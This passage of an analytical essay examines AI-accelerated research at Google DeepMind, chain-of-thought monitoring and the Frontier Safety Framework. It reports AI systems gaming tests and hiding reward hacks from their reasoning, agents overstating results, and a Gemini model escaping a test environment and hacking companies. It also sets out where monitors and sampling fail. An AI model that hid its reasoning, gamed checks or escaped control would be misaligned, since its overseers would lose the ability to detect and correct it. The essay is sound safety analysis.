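| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. Better models could explain the rise, but researchers may also have learned what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the same months.

A change in the mix of delegated tasks could have a large effect on the overall success rate. Udinmwen (2026) reported for the technology site TechRadar that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. At those rates, a team that delegated only inference coding in March would have a success rate of 25%. If checks on training runs made up 39% of its delegated tasks by October, and the rest were still inference coding,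 its success rate would be 46%, even though the agents had not improved at anything. Some of the real change at OpenAI surely came from newer models being better, but the headline doubling doesn't separate that improvement from a change in the mix.

The other numbers measure the increase in activity. By October, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI does not suggest that an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, which would mean its research staff had in effect grown nearly sevenfold. In September it warned that overall progress probably would not keep up with its measures of agent use, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck and compute is also a limit. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Very little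 of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Researchers' opinions of the agents are mixed. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests they value the agents highly, though the question was hypothetical and they may be less willing to give up colleagues in practice. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

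The same interviews contain the best support for the idea that Kavukcuoglu was thinking of later models. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. If AI's role at OpenAI changed that much between two closely related models, it could also have changed between Argon and Neon.

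### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has looked for acceleration at Google's two main rivals and found it at both.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. In a report on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speedup for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

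METR's figure for Anthropic allows a rough estimate of Google's speedup. Mowshowitz dates the faster period from October 2025. If Google had been exactly on its trend line then and had sped up as much as Anthropic, it would have gained 1.9 times its usual 0.1 points a month. That is about 2.3 points in a year instead of 1.2, so Argon would have scored 1.1 points above the line. It scored 0.3 above, which corresponds to a speedup of 1.25 times if the whole lead came from faster research. Google may have started the year below the trend, in which case its real speedup was greater, and the two indexes may not behave alike. Still, Argon's score gives little reason to think that Google had accelerated as much as Anthropic by October.

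According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, when its Mythos model launched, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The acceleration became clear only when METR added the unreleased models. A single data point for Argon might therefore miss an acceleration already under way inside Google.

METR's causal claim is also less secure than its measurement, because METR did not run a controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, but this estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable with Google's 11.9%. In *AI R&D-relevant model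 capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR review of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* records the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Each token is scored by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss is the average of these scores. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss is 0.51.

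METR analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Under standard scaling laws it should have slowed down. These laws have roughly the form

loss = *E* + *A* / compute^*α*

where *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of what is left above the floor. If that fraction is 20%, a distance of 1.00 shrinks to 0.80 and then to 0.64, so the second tenfold increase buys less than the first.

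More compute is therefore a poor explanation for the change. If the same formula applies throughout, loss can fall seven times as fast only if the logarithm of compute grows at least seven times as fast. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow more than 16,000-fold (4⁷) a year. Better methods or better data must account for most of the improvement. The loss record can't show whether people or AI found them, but staff credited Codex with pretraining insights, which suggests that AI had some part in it.

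So AI-assisted research could plausibly have a large effect at a frontier laboratory in late 2026, and Kavukcuoglu's claim is easier to believe than it would have been a year earlier. But Google's measurements do not show one, and the company does not appear to have published a loss record for Gemini. A record like OpenAI's, or index scores for a series of unreleased Gemini models, would test his claim far better than Argon's single score.

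## Reading the agents' reasoning before they act

The AI researchers in Epoch AI's test overstated their results in their reports, though one of them, Fable 5, was much franker in its working notes. Kavukcuoglu described a safeguard that relies on this kind of frankness. According to Faisal, he said on the November podcast that Google DeepMind does not reward its agents' internal chains of thought during training. This leaves the agents' intentions unfiltered, and people can review them in ordinary language before the agents act.

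Reading the agents' reasoning before they act is the most specific safeguard in the accounts of what he said that month. Suppose an agent is comparing a new training method with an old one and plans to give the old one fewer training steps. The logs will show only two runs that finished normally. In its reasoning, the agent might write that a short baseline makes the new method look better, or that the cluster was busy. Someone who reads this beforehand can fix the comparison with one message, but if no one finds out until a month later, the team may have to remove the method from a half-trained Gemini.

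Some actions also can't be undone. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) recount in *Suspicious Minds* that Gemini broke out of a third-party testing environment in 2026 and hacked several companies. A record of the model's reasoning would help people investigate such a case, but reading it afterward wouldn't prevent the harm to the companies.

Faisal's account establishes only that people *can* read the reasoning, not that an agent has to wait until someone has.

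### What a reward does to the reasoning

*What's your AI thinking?* (Tekofsky, 2025) compares a model's chain of thought to a scratch pad for notes to itself. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and a person, a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

If the chain of thought is not rewarded, the grader sees only the answer. Training still changes the reasoning, because each update normally applies to the whole attempt, so reasoning that tends to come before a good answer becomes more common. But the model gets no extra reward for making its reasoning look good.

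Scoring a model's reasoning as well as its results can go wrong, even if the penalty is only for writing that it is about to cheat on a test. In an invented example, a model has to make a program faster, and a timing test scores the result. At first, 80% of its attempts are honest and score 0.5 on average. In another 18%, it cheats the timing test and mentions this in its reasoning, and in the last 2% it cheats without mentioning it. Both kinds of cheating score 0.9.

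In a simple model of training, the share of each kind of attempt after an amount of training *t* is proportional to

starting share × e^(*t* × score)

Now suppose the grader deducts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions the cheat, so that those attempts score only 0.4. The rounded results are:

| | Honest | Cheats and mentions it | Cheats without mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 18% | 2% |
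| No penalty, *t* = 5 | 35% | 58% | 6% |
| No penalty, *t* = 10 | 7% | 84% | 9% |
| Penalty, *t* = 5 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| Penalty, *t* = 10 | 41% | 3% | 56% |

By *t* = 5 the true rate of cheating has risen from 20% of attempts to 24%, but someone reading the reasoning would see it fall from 18% to 10%, so the penalty seems to be working. By *t* = 10 the true rate is 59%, and the reader would see 3%.

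The model cheats even more without the penalty, in 93% of attempts. But nine in ten of those cheats appear in its reasoning, so the developers can see that their timing test is broken and repair it. Leaving the reasoning alone therefore preserves the evidence of dishonesty, but it doesn't make a model honest, and people still have to act on what they find.

Researchers have begun to measure such pressures in real models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December, introduced a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common.

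*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a short analysis from Google's Gemini 4 Argon report of what happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning. Google looked at an existing small training run that was not part of any production model and counted reward hacks, which are solutions that earn a high score without properly doing the task. The share of hacks left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible in training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

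If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10%. The fall in vocabulary was much steeper, so the model may also have described the remaining mentioned hacks more blandly.

This was one small run, and Google analysed it after the fact. Still, the comparison between the two runs is better evidence for Kavukcuoglu's safeguard than anything in the accounts of the podcast. It also shows that the rule is easy to break, since at least one training run at Google exposed the reasoning to this pressure. The safeguard therefore depends on every team setting up its training correctly, and agents that run their own experiments would have to follow the same rule.

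### What the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning that nobody has rewarded can still be incomplete. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of whether models mention what influenced their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's site. If a model picks B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed its answer, and a complete account of its reasoning would mention the hint. The hints did sway the models, but the models frequently left them out of their chains of thought.

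If a reviewer finds bad motives in 2% of the agents' plans, the true figure is at least 2%. It is 4% if agents mention such motives only half the time, and 8% if they mention them a quarter of the time. The reviewer can't determine which figure is right from the reasoning alone.

Two papers from 15 July 2025 take different but compatible positions on how much this matters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argued that written reasoning can mislead, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers invest in monitoring such reasoning. Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. A monitor can be useful without meeting the standard for an explanation, which has to reliably give the real causes of an answer. It only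 has to catch some misbehaviour that people would otherwise miss, and Korbak and colleagues accept that some will go unnoticed.

The argument for trusting the reasoning of research agents in particular is that their work is hard. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker argued that on sufficiently difficult tasks a model has to write legible reasoning because it needs the text as working memory. Similarly, most people can work out 7 × 12 in their heads but need paper for 4,738 × 2,916. The speaker cited work by METR and Google DeepMind suggesting that reasoning becomes more faithful as tasks get harder, and thought researchers had overstated the problem of unfaithful reasoning by studying tasks that need no written reasoning.

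Unlike following a hint, planning a week of experiments on Gemini isn't that kind of task, so the agents' reasoning is probably more informative than Anthropic's results alone suggest. But the argument covers only the steps a task requires. An agent that sets up 50 training runs has to keep track of their settings and will probably write them down, whereas its reason for preferring one method to another may be too short to need writing down.

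A model's ability to control what its reasoning looks like also matters. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) introduced a test of this ability and found it weak in the leading reasoning models. OpenAI considered this reassuring, presumably because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request would have trouble making it look acceptable to a reader.

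The evidence on Gemini is less reassuring. Cheng wrote in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that Gemini models in general have more than OpenAI's. Nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because the test did not exist yet. Cheng's evidence is a chart in a forum post, and a model that can control its chain of thought may not do so. But Kavukcuoglu's safeguard is for Gemini agents, so a low score for OpenAI's models does little to support it.

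Google DeepMind's fullest public argument for this kind of monitoring is probably "The case for reasoning transparency", an essay by its researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan. The DeepMind Institute, the laboratory's outlet for essays about AGI, published it. Shah and Dragan argue that the chain of thought is a window into an AI's reasoning that lets people monitor it for scheming and deception, and that "we must strive to keep that window open". Dragan and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had already signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues.

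"Strive" suggests more work than Kavukcuoglu's remark does. A laboratory can decide once that its graders will not look at the reasoning, but keeping the reasoning informative may take many more decisions, some of which would make Gemini slower or more expensive.

### Why the reasoning may become less informative

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how choices made throughout a model's development affect how well its written reasoning can be monitored. It used two indirect measures, how much a model can do without writing out any reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase their control over the reasoning they wrote. OpenAI called both measures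 imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

OpenAI measured the quality of a base model (the result of pretraining) by its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's loss has been falling much faster since early 2026, so if the link between base model quality and the ability to work without written reasoning holds, that ability should be growing faster in its models too.

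This weakens the working-memory argument over time. Models will still have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, but fewer tasks will be hard enough to require it. A plan that takes a page of reasoning this year might take a line next year, and the reviewer would then have only that line to read.

Google's position on this curve is unclear. On 5 December draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled evidence for the link and called on all frontier labs to publish how it looks for their own models, as OpenAI had done. draganover also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond monitoring the chain of thought. If they are right to prepare for that, Google's most specific safeguard may be useful only for a limited time.

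Architecture could shorten it further. In September, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned of a race into unmonitorability. He had co-authored the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. OpenAI had nevertheless released the model that started the debate, so knowing about the problem is not enough to make a laboratory avoid it.

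Self-improvement could make the agents' reasoning harder to monitor without any bad intention on their part. Suppose Google's engineers ask agents to make Gemini cheaper to run. Long chains of thought cost money, so a method that halves their length without reducing accuracy will score very well, and a person who checks speed and accuracy will approve it. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) notes that compression can make reasoning less monitorable, so the agents could weaken the safeguard by doing what the engineers asked.

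Bakker and Anwar's main result is more hopeful. They add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

If a model is equally likely to give any of four answers, the uncertainty is two bits. Its reasoning gives the reader both bits if it makes the answer certain, and none if it leaves all four equally likely. Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had been damaged in different ways. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had picked up the problem from synthetic documents. The method made all three easier to monitor, and it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without such damage.

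If rewarding informative reasoning works on larger models, the rule "don't reward the reasoning" is too strict. The damage in Google's small run came from pressure to make the reasoning look innocent, which a reward for being informative need not create. However, a model could earn that reward by writing "I will choose C", which predicts its answer perfectly but doesn't explain it. The researchers also tested models they had chosen for the purpose, so keeping the reasoning out of the reward is still the safer default for Gemini.

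The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers run standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful their models' reasoning is, and report the results in model cards. It describes monitoring a model's reasoning as one layer of safety among several. Running these tests on each new Gemini would show whether the models' reasoning was becoming less informative.

### How much people can read

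Even perfectly faithful reasoning is useless if nobody has time to read it. Google has not said how much its agents produce, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 200 agents each propose 30 experiments a day, for a total of 6,000 plans, and a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day.

A reviewer might need ten minutes to read a short summary of a plan, but more than three hours to read the full reasoning. The second figure is a rough estimate based on Argon's average of 62,000 output tokens per task on Artificial Analysis's index. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 46,500 words, and the estimate assumes a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

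| What people read | Hours of reading a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of every plan | 1,000 | 167 |
| The full reasoning behind every plan | 19,375 | 3,230 |
| Summaries of a random 5% | 50 | 9 |
| The full reasoning behind the 60 most important plans | 194 | 33 |

It is hard to imagine any company employing over 3,000 people to read raw reasoning all day. Google could afford 167 reviewers to read summaries instead, but if the agents write those summaries, the reviewers are again relying on an agent's account of its own work.

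Sampling is much cheaper. With a random 5%, each bad plan has a 95% chance of escaping review. If there are *k* bad plans, the chance that reviewers see none of them is about 0.95^*k*:

- With one bad plan, it is 95%.
- With ten, it is 60%.
- With one a day for 30 days, it is 21%.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every bad plan they read. If they recognise only 70%, the last figure rises to 34%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a recurring problem, since reviewers will probably catch an agent that misreports its baselines every day within a couple of months. It is a poor way to catch a single serious mistake, and it loses most of the appeal of Kavukcuoglu's safeguard, because the other 5,700 experiments a day go ahead before anyone has read the reasoning.

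Picking the most important plans to review looks better. Thirty-three reviewers could read everything behind the 60 experiments that use the most compute or that might change the next Gemini. But someone must be able to identify those experiments in advance, and some serious errors start small. A faulty test that an agent writes for a minor experiment could end up in hundreds of later ones.

Few people have much practice at this kind of reading. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research does it as a job, to understand how models think about what they are doing. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* suggests he may have read as much frontier chain of thought as anyone in the world. Users normally don't see this chain of thought, so most new reviewers would have no experience reading it.

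The reasoning is often ambiguous, too. OpenAI found a growing amount of what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone is grading or overseeing it. OpenAI does not consider this harmful in itself and warns that it may be hard to classify. A reviewer with ten minutes per plan would have to decide whether a remark about the grader was a sign of trouble or a sensible observation. In later models, the remark may no longer appear.

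A Google survey includes figures on checking, although it covers scientists in general. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined this survey of more than 600 scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Gemini. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of this time back into research.

Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, among those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the savings checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

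Checking AI's work is manageable when AI saves a day a week, but it might not be when agents do most of the work. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day. If each agent workday saved a researcher a full day and a quarter of the time saved went into checking, every researcher would have to spend 1.4 days checking each day's work. If a tenth went into checking, it would take a little over half a day. An agent's workday accomplishes less than a person's, so the actual amount of checking is smaller, but it will grow with the agents' output unless checking becomes faster.

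The survey also found that 41% of the scientists had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. AI researchers can test their ideas in software, so the bottleneck for Gemini is more likely to be compute or people's attention.

There are two other reasons not to apply these figures directly to Google DeepMind. The scientists came from online panels, which Hall points out may overrepresent frequent AI users. They were also checking whether the output was right, whereas someone reading an agent's reasoning must work out its intentions as well.

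### When AI does the reading

A second model could read all 6,000 plans and pass the suspicious ones to people. Google DeepMind's interpretability team already has some experience with this. In an informal research update, the team described using AI raters to look for particular behaviours in Gemini's thoughts and responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. It warned that many of the cases the raters flagged were probably false positives.

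False positives are hard to avoid when real problems are rare. Suppose that six of the 6,000 plans are bad, and that the reviewing model catches 90% of bad plans and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. It will flag five or six bad plans a day along with about 120 good ones. At ten minutes each, people need 21 hours to review them all, so four reviewers are enough, instead of the 167 needed to read every plan. But more than 95% of the plans they read will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but usually let more bad plans through.

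Reviewing plans before agents act is also difficult because an agent's reasoning is often the main clue, with no results yet to compare it with. Monitors can miss problems when they have little else to go on, according to research covered in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026). It would help to show the reviewing model the code the agent is about to run as well as the agent's reasons for running it.

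Reading each agent's reasoning separately may also miss what the agents do together. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), another DeepMind Institute essay, suggests that AGI may come from societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any single model. In Gemini's development, one agent might choose the training data, another write the test and a third interpret the score. Each could give a sensible account of its own step even if the test contained questions from the training data.

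Once an AI does most of the reading, people's confidence in the agents depends on their confidence in the reviewer. Adding a second reviewing model helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of bad plans, together they miss 1% when their errors are unrelated, but still 10% when they miss the same plans. Two Gemini models trained on much of the same data could easily be closer to 10%. Google could use another company's model, but it would then have to show a competitor's system its plans for the next Gemini.

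People can test a reviewing model by giving it plans with known faults, but this measures its catch rate only for the kinds of fault they thought to include. They can also read a random sample of the plans it passed. If one in 10,000 of those plans is faulty, they would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one, because (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 is about 0.05. If each plan's summary takes ten minutes to read and each person reads for six hours a day, that would take 33 people about five weeks.

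Google must also keep the reviewer's verdicts out of the agents' training. If a flag lowers an agent's reward, Google is again penalising what the reasoning mentions, which favours agents that cheat without mentioning it. Developers can create a milder version of this pressure without any formal reward if they repeatedly keep whichever candidate model gets fewer flags. This favours models that behave well, but also models that misbehave without showing it in their reasoning, and developers can't tell from the flags which kind they have kept.

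In this arrangement, a person can still stop any experiment, but would see only the 125 or so of the day's 6,000 plans that a model selected.

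## The thresholds that are meant to trigger safeguards

Google's own rules determine how many of those plans people must read and whether an agent has to wait for them to do so. The most relevant rules are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), under which the company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests new models for them, and adds safeguards when a model is close to having them.

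The current version of the Frontier Safety Framework, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. Earlier ones came out in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the September version as an expansion of the risks covered. Version 3.1 merged the previously exploratory rules on misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) with the rules on AI research. It also added a lower tier of thresholds, a section on internal governance, and tighter security against insiders and non-state attackers for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 is the only one Google published without a press release.

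### How a level works

A critical capability level is the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. To set one, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. For example, for AI to improve faster than anyone can build defences, a model would need to be able to speed up AI research a great deal. Tracked capability levels, the new lower tier, cover harm that would be significant but not severe.

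Google DeepMind checks a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company. It relies mainly on "early warning evaluations", which test for the dangers it has identified. The testers try to give the model suitable tools and enough compute, so that they measure what people could get it to do. Later versions get a less extensive check after each round of post-training (the training that follows pretraining). They need the full assessment again only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.

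Because the tests are periodic, a model could reach a critical level between two of them. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below each level. When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. The plan usually consists mostly of safeguards. But if staff judge that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, they may move the alert threshold instead. That is sensible when a test proves too easy, but it means that the first response to an alert can be to make the alert less sensitive.

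If the model reaches the critical level, Google DeepMind also has to write a safety case. This is an argument, with evidence that others can assess, that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

### The levels for AI research and human control

Three of the levels bear on models that help build models. "ML R&D" in their names is short for machine learning research and development.

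| Level | When a model reaches it | Harm it is meant to prevent | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 (critical) | Google has used it to speed up AI development, and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A thief uses the model to build more powerful ones, and society loses the ability to adapt to AI and govern it | Security level 3, plus a safety case and safeguards on its use |
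| ML R&D automation level 1 (critical) | It can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Attackers, or AI systems themselves, quickly reach far greater capabilities, with no effective defence against them | Security level 4, plus a safety case and safeguards on its use |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | It understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | A misaligned model evades the people supervising it | Periodic risk assessments, with more safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

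The security levels come from the research organisation RAND and describe how well a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are protected. Level 3 may include measures that stop any one person from reaching the weights alone. Level 4 may isolate the weights and harden the data centres around them. Google DeepMind recommends these levels to the whole industry, but it can accept lower security if it judges that adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every laboratory reasoned this way, security could stay low at all of them.

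Strong security makes it harder for someone to steal Gemini, or for Gemini to copy itself out of the company, but it does little to help a researcher judge whether an agent with legitimate access is running a fair experiment. Safeguards on how the model is used are closer to human oversight. Google DeepMind's examples are limiting what the model can access, monitoring it and escalating problems, auditing, and alignment training. The company chooses among these case by case.

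The automation level is hard to apply because "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and a model may reach those two points years apart. If one team works on kernels like the ones AlphaEvolve improved, a model could replace it long before replacing the people who choose Gemini's architecture. The severity of the harm and the recommendation of level 4 security suggest that Google DeepMind means every team, but it would be better if the company said so.

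The cost condition can also delay the trigger. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year and agents could do all its work for $50 million. Google could afford that and might pay it for the speed, but the model would not have reached the level. If the agents' cost then halved each year, it would be $12.5 million after two years, and the model would probably reach the level without any new abilities.

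More surprisingly, undermining human control has no critical level of its own. According to the AI Agent Index, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro against two levels for instrumental reasoning, and the model reached neither. Version 3.1 of the framework has a single tracked level in this area, with no safety case or numbered security level. The reasoning seems to be that misalignment becomes severely dangerous when a model is also good at AI research. That is plausible for the worst outcomes, but the Gemini model that broke out of a testing environment in 2026 and hacked several companies did not need to speed up AI research to do so. The framework does have a critical level for cyberattacks, but Google wrote it to address people misusing a model, and its safeguards on use are mandatory only for releases outside the company.

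### Use inside the company

For the three levels in the table, the rules also cover what Google DeepMind calls high-risk internal deployments. One of its two examples is using a model to automate AI research. The agents Kavukcuoglu described on the November podcast fit that example well.

However, the review applies only after a model has reached one of the levels. Until then, Google can give it any amount of research work without a safety case.

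The framework also ties the full assessment of a new model to its first release outside the company, but its developers can use the model before then. If Google's agents switched to a new model two months before release, they could do two months of research with it before the assessment was due. Google DeepMind says that it applies its risk process throughout development "as appropriate", and that an alert on one model should give warning about the next. Such a warning works if the next model is only a little better.

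Another exemption, for "further development", lets Google continue training a model that has reached the automation level before anyone has approved a safety case, provided that security is adequate. Using that model to train a different one would presumably count as automating research and need approval. It is less clear whether approval is needed when a model still in training writes tasks for its own next round of training, because this is both development and automated research.

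### Who decides

A model that has reached a critical level goes into risky use only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind doesn't identify this function. The framework's governance section is three sentences long and refers to clearly allocated responsibilities, escalation procedures, and legal, compliance and safety reviews. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

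The framework does not assign its decisions to either of the two obvious candidates, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council. The Responsibility and Safety Council monitors emerging risks, reviews safety assessments and puts safeguards in place (Google DeepMind, December 2025). The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, works with it on extreme risks from powerful AGI systems, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page.

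The framework allows either a committee that can overrule Kavukcuoglu and refuse a deployment or one that only advises him. The difference matters a great deal for self-improving models, because Kavukcuoglu is responsible for getting Gemini released, and advice is a much weaker check on someone with a deadline.

The standard they apply is also loose. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Some discretion is unavoidable, since nobody can calculate the probability that a misaligned agent will spoil a training run, but this makes it more important who exercises that discretion.

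### Argon, from test to decision

Google's published dates and rules give the outline of how Gemini 4 Argon went through this procedure.

Argon needed the full assessment because it was a new frontier model. For the two AI research levels, Google could use evidence of its own progress as well as tests. Google DeepMind says it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is a fair guide to what the model can do there. Tests for misuse have to be conservative, it says, because a criminal might try much harder than Google's testers to get help with a weapon. For Argon, the evidence included engineering tasks, agents' share of code submissions, and a comparison with the capability trend.

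Google may have used the framework's exception for small releases to trusted testers when it made the limited release on 30 September, reported in AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The exception allows a release without the full assessment if the governance function accepts the risk even assuming the model has already reached a level.

General release followed on 13 October. Google updated the model card that day, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to safety. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the card lists both AI research levels as "CCL not reached". FutureSearch also judged Google DeepMind to be well short of the alert thresholds and estimated a roughly 31% chance of a reported crossing before the end of 2027.

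The two main findings in Google's report correspond to the two levels. If AI has not significantly accelerated research from end to end, Argon has not reached the acceleration level. If people are still involved in the components that AI is automating, Argon has probably not reached the automation level either, though that depends on whether the work still needs them.

Under the framework, a model that has reached no level automatically counts as an acceptable risk, so these two levels did not require Argon to have a safety case or security level 3.

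Google also tested Argon against the stealth and situational awareness level, but FutureSearch's summary does not include the result. The report also contains a roughly ten-page assessment of overall loss-of-control risk, including the key assumptions behind its conclusions. The framework requires a misalignment risk assessment once a model reaches the stealth level, but Google may also do one voluntarily, so the assessment does not prove that Argon reached that level.

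If Argon had reached the acceleration level, Google would have had to choose safeguards, try to break them, and write a safety case covering its own agents as well as outside users. The governance function would have had to approve that case before the agents could use Argon to automate AI research. Training could have continued in the meantime.

### Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

The Argon verdict appears to be the latest that Google has published on these levels. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Argon but none for the other three Gemini 4 models. The newest entry was from 5 November, so the list may have been out of date, but Google had released all three models by then.

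Google may have run the tests even if it published no card, because the framework requires assessments but doesn't require Google to publish each one. In 2025, when critics complained about the short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson said that fuller safety reports would come "once per model family", according to Fortune. If that is still the policy, the Argon report may be the only full one for Gemini 4.

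The framework required a full assessment of Carbon if it came from its own foundational training run, which would make it a new model. If Carbon came mainly from Argon's run, it counts as a version of Argon, and Google had to repeat the assessment only if it judged that the improvement could undermine the earlier conclusion.

There are good reasons to think Carbon deserved a fresh look. In *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Kavukcuoglu highlighted its ability to handle long tasks, which is much of what automating research requires. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Artificial Analysis scored Carbon 59 on its index. Argon had scored 53 in September, possibly on an earlier version of that index.

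In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the model as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. This is relevant to the automation level, which is defined partly by cost.

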